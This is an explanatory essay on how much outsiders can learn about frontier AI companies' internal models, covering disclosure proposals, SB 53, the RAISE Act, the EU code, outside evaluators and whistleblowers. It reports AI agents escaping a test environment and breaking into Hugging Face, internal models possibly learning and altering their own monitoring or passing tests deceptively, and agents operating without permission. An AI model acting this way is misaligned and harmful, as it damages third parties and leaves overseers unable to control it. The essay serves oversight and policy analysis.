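Customers usually can't run a model for as long, or as many times, as its developer can. Suppose a model solves a difficult problem in 20% of attempts. A customer who tries once will usually see it fail, and could reasonably conclude that it can't do the task. A research team that tries 20 times with the same model, and can tell when an attempt has worked, will get a solution almost 99% of the time (1 − 0.8²⁰).

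### What only the company knows

When a company doesn't release a model, outsiders may not know that it exists. Even if they do, they usually can't find out how the company uses it. In 2025, Stix and colleagues set out what outsiders would need to know. Most of these researchers worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

Outsiders cannot see which version of a model the staff are using. Employees can train copies of a model on different data for different jobs. Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that one tested system can turn into several variants that then change separately. Some variants may have no safeguards, like the helpful-only versions that testers use. Employees may also be able to rewrite the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour. Stix and colleagues note that someone with this power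 could tell a model always to act in that person's interest.

Outsiders also don't know what an internal model has permission to do. If it can read all the company's code, it may be able to learn how the company monitors it. If it can also add code to the company's systems, it may change them before a person has checked the work. Stix and colleagues expected people to struggle to keep up with the amount of code models would write.

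Outsiders also cannot observe who can use the model. It might be everyone in the company, a few teams, or only the chief executive and a handful of others. Restricting access makes theft and misuse less likely, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice a problem or object to how the company's leaders use the model. Increasingly, a model's users may also include other AI systems.

The risks also depend heavily on what the model is used for. An employee might have it tidy up an email, do part of a project, or run whole projects and make its own decisions. A company could truthfully say "our staff use it" in all three cases.

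The most important thing outsiders can't see may be how internal models affect the speed of research. Stix and colleagues write that for about a decade, AI progress was visible enough for people to predict roughly where it was going. If internal models do much of the research, progress may speed up well before the public sees the results. Something like this seems to have started at Anthropic, according to METR's heavily redacted assessment.

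Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had little direct evidence of what companies were doing in 2025. Much of their primer is about what could happen without outsiders noticing.

### Whether delay leaves society less prepared

*Beware delaying public deployment*, written for AI Futures Notes in mid-2026, argues that holding back a finished model can make the world less safe. Its author belongs to the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research.

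On this argument, a company may already have made the important mistake by the time it decides whether to release a very dangerous model. Suppose a company uses an internal model to build a better one, and uses that to build one better still. If the first model has goals that its developers didn't intend, or secretly serves a few people at the company, its successors may turn out the same way. Tests before release would then come too late, partly because the model might be capable enough to pass them anyway. Meanwhile the public, having seen only much weaker models, would have little reason to demand action.

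The author therefore tentatively recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. Once models can do most AI research, companies should ideally release them before using them for that research, which would reverse the current order.

The main objections are that release also helps criminals and rival developers. The author thinks the help to rivals may be the biggest drawback. The author also accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, but is unsure about the next few years.

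Delaney and Acharya put more weight than the author does on the time that delaying a release gives defenders to prepare, which they call an "adaptation buffer". The selected organisations had such a buffer in the nine weeks between Mythos Preview's announcement and Fable 5's release.

But this worked because Anthropic knew what the danger was and who could do something about it. It is much harder to choose which teachers, employers or legislators should get early access, or to know what they should prepare for. Delay therefore makes more sense for a specific danger such as hacking than as a way of getting society used to more capable AI. Even then, it gives nobody time to prepare if the company keeps the model secret.

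### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 showed how late both outsiders and the developer can learn about an internal model. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that an internal research prototype led the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part.

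The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it told the public a day later. *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that OpenAI described the prototype in that first statement as even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

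The public learned the size of the attack only on 26 August, more than six weeks after it happened. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part, not one or two as previously thought. The number came from an independent investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), for which two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. The investigators said that, beyond what they noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

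Releasing the prototype earlier would not necessarily have prevented any of this. Both models were running without the usual public safeguards, and Forlini reports that OpenAI had let them reason for far longer than its customers can. But outsiders can now study GPT-5.6 Sol for similar behaviour, while they can study the prototype only if OpenAI gives them access.

The incident also became known partly because it had a victim outside OpenAI. If the agents had broken only into OpenAI's own systems, nobody else would have known there was anything to investigate.

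According to a blog post by Lex (2026), Hugging Face couldn't use the leading commercial models to analyse the attack because their safeguards didn't distinguish between attackers and the people responding to them. It instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly cover internal use of models, and European Union rules cover some of it. The two state laws are very similar, and their strictest rules apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's code of practice, which developers can choose to sign, sets out how they can comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

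| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 | Signed December 2025, in force from January 2027 | Published July 2025, with the underlying duties in force since August 2025 |
| Risks from internal use | Developers must explain publicly how they assess them | The same | Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life |
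| Regular reports on internal use | Confidential summaries every quarter | The same | None for a purely internal model, beyond a general description of the company's safety process |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

Both American laws require developers to publish a report on a new model's risks when they release the model, but not when their staff start using it. The quarterly summaries of internal risks go only to officials. So while a company keeps a model internal, the public is entitled to a general description of how the company handles such risks, but not to anything about that model.

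This arrangement may even discourage release slightly. AI Futures Notes raises the concern that such rules add to the work required before releasing a model, without doing much to slow internal use. The extra work is probably not a major consideration for a company with billions in revenue, but it is counterproductive if the aim is to keep outsiders informed.

Shorter deadlines for reporting incidents would not have helped much in July either, because the deadlines run from when a developer learns of an incident, and OpenAI spoke publicly the day after it found out.

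Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these rules. First, it is often unclear whether the rules apply. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Daily use by a thousand engineers surely counts, but a month of use by ten researchers might not, even if they are using the model to design the next one.

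It is also unclear how far the EU's AI Act covers internal models. The Act applies to an AI system that a company puts into service "for own use", which seems to include internal deployment. It exempts systems built purely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that using AI to develop commercial models shouldn't qualify. They think the Act would cover most internal models in regular use if the company uses them in the EU. It is less clear whether the Act applies if an American company uses a model only in San Francisco.

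The second gap is that internal models can change continuously, while the rules are mostly written for models that a company finishes, assesses and then leaves alone. Developers set their own threshold for reporting changes. Suppose a company reports only updates that raise a model's score by at least 3 points, and then improves the model by 1 point every week. After a quarter the model is 13 points better, and the company has never had to report a change. Its next quarterly summary should mention the improvement, but by then staff may have been using the better model for weeks.

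The third gap is that regulators can't see what companies have. They get summaries without the underlying test results, and they can't independently check what a company tells them. Developers have to register with New York every two years, so the state will know which ones to watch, but registration doesn't reveal what models they have. Kwon and Casper also discuss a bill in the US Congress that would let officials demand a model's code and weights. To use this power, officials would have to know that a model worth demanding existed, and they would have few clues about one that never leaves the company.

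Regulators get many clues about a released model even if its developer tells them nothing, because customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. A law on internal models has to make up for the lack of these sources, and a short confidential summary from the developer is far from enough.

### What companies could disclose

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest specific questions that companies should answer. They include any model that staff use for sensitive work such as AI research or producing training data, even if it is also on sale, because a company may give a public model much wider permissions internally. The questions fall into four categories:

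- **Capabilities:** how internal models differ from public ones, how they score on a few relevant benchmarks, and how much of the company's internal computing they use.
- **Usage:** what the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how many of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** how the company monitors and restricts the models, and whether it has tried to get round its own safeguards.
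- **Governance:** who can use the models, what they may not use them for, and what happens when something goes wrong.

Charnock and colleagues accept that this is a lot to ask, and pick out four questions they think would be especially useful and fairly easy to answer. They say companies should disclose how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards they use, which worrying behaviours they look for, and how much of the training process people still check.

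The question about capabilities is almost a question about the capability gap. Anthropic partly answered it in December 2026 by publishing scores for an internal model and for Fable 5.2. Charnock and colleagues want companies to report at least every 90 days, and sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. They prefer a separate report to a section in a system card, because a company that releases no models publishes no system cards. Even when a company does release a model, the system card sometimes comes weeks late.

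Disclosing these answers could help competitors. If a company revealed that it had suddenly moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. This is sensible, but the public would again have to rely on somebody else's judgment on the most sensitive subjects.

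Readers also can't easily check what a company publishes about an internal model. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a false statement would stay on the record and might embarrass them later. This argument is reasonable for outright lies, which somebody may eventually expose, but weaker for true statements that omit something important. Even an honest report may also fail to convince readers.

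In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the claims about automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of the main pieces of evidence was a staff survey, which METR thought revealed little about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were imprecise. An ordinary reader would have struggled to reach that view, because the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence. A sceptic could at least have run a separate test on the released Claude models.

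### Testers and evaluators

Outside testers see more than the public does, and sooner, but their access is usually brief. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists how long testers had with various models, based on system cards and testers' own reports. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong.

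The list gives a definite testing period for ten models or pairs of models released between September 2024 and April 2026. For six of them, no documented testing period was longer than eight days. METR had about a week with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and with GPT-4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of that model because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken too long.

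The EU code says that 20 business days is an appropriate minimum for most evaluations of serious risks. Only GPT-5 seems to have met this minimum. METR received its first version of GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before the launch, but it is unclear whether METR's access lasted until the launch.

A longer period would help, but a more basic limitation is that companies arrange most of these tests because they are about to release a model. Without a launch, testers have no obvious deadline, and companies may have no reason to invite them.

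METR's *Frontier Risk Report* tried to address this problem by assessing companies instead of launches. METR could read the full reasoning of four companies' internal models. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started operating on a small scale without permission, but could not have made this hard to stop. Customers could not have found this out, because it depended on how the companies monitored their own systems.

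The companies could not veto the report, but they controlled which non-public evidence appeared in it. They could also drop out without the public knowing, at any point before they approved the use of that evidence. METR says it depends on good relations with the companies, and one reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't particularly relevant, and it tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies.

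Evaluators can find specific faults if companies let them look closely enough. In early 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to bypass some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and Charnock and colleagues report that he found several new weaknesses. The public could not have found them because only Anthropic's staff use those systems.

Companies may still edit what evaluators publish. Lucas Sato of METR explained that its public report on GPT-5 left out details of OpenAI's answers to a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background to an interim report. He said none of this affected the conclusions. The redactions at Anthropic covered much more important evidence.

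In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could follow an internal model from the day staff began using it, without waiting for a launch or an accident. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying METR's 11-week assessment was separate from this promise but "a good illustration of why we think evaluators are a good idea".

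The assessment did reveal a lot, as he says. But to replace some of the scrutiny that comes with release, embedded evaluators would need a right to publish that the company could limit only for narrow reasons. Preferably, someone other than the company would decide whether those reasons apply.

Outsiders would also need access to investigate when something goes wrong. The Decoder reports METR's view that investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete records of what happened, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, investigators had six days and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions. That was enough to correct the public's idea of how many agents took part, but not to establish what in the agents' training had made them behave this way.

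### Employees who speak up

Employees don't need an invitation to see an internal model, and they may know about a problem before any evaluator does. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Large developers must also give them a way to report concerns anonymously and update them monthly on the investigation. According to Kwon and Casper, the RAISE Act has no equivalent.

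This protection is narrow. It probably covers a safety tester who finds that a model can evade its monitors, but it may not cover a programmer who notices that the new internal model has doubled her team's speed. It isn't clear that she has anything to report, since nobody has broken a rule and no accident has happened. Yet the public would learn the most about the gap between internal and released models from this sort of information.

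An employee also has to realise that something is important, and accept that speaking out may end their career even if the law forbids retaliation. That may be why the employees who spoke to Axios in November 2026 stayed anonymous.

### Release compared with its substitutes

| | Who sees | What they see | When | Whether they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Anyone who pays | The public version, with its safeguards | From the launch | Yes |
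| Reports to American regulators | A few officials | The developer's summary of the risks | Every quarter | No, the summaries are confidential |
| Voluntary disclosure | Everyone | What the developer decides to report | Whenever it likes, or every 90 days under Charnock and colleagues' proposal | Yes, but they can't check it |
| Testing before release | A few organisations | An early version of the model | Usually for one to three weeks | Usually, within the limits of their agreement |
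| Evaluators inside the company | A handful of people | Internal models, full reasoning, staff and data | For days or months so far, by invitation | Their conclusions, but often not all the evidence |
| Whistleblowing | Officials, or journalists | What one employee happens to know | Unpredictable | Sometimes, and at some risk to the employee |

Some things are easier to observe from inside a company than through a public release. An evaluator working inside the company can see a model's full reasoning and permissions, which no customer sees, and can do so months before release. Such an evaluator is much more useful than a large customer base for judging whether a company controls its own agents.

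Public access is better at revealing things that nobody thought to look for. METR went into Anthropic with specific questions about the speed of research. The people who found Grok's instructions or GPT-4o's flattery had no such questions in mind, and most of them weren't evaluators.

Competition may push companies to release models, but it gives them much less reason to admit evaluators or publish what their internal models can do. A company might do so to look more responsible than its rivals, and Charnock and colleagues hope that some will. But concern about rivals is also the usual reason companies redact what evaluators find. So if competition leads companies to keep their best models for their own research, it will also make them more reluctant to let anyone explain what those models are doing.
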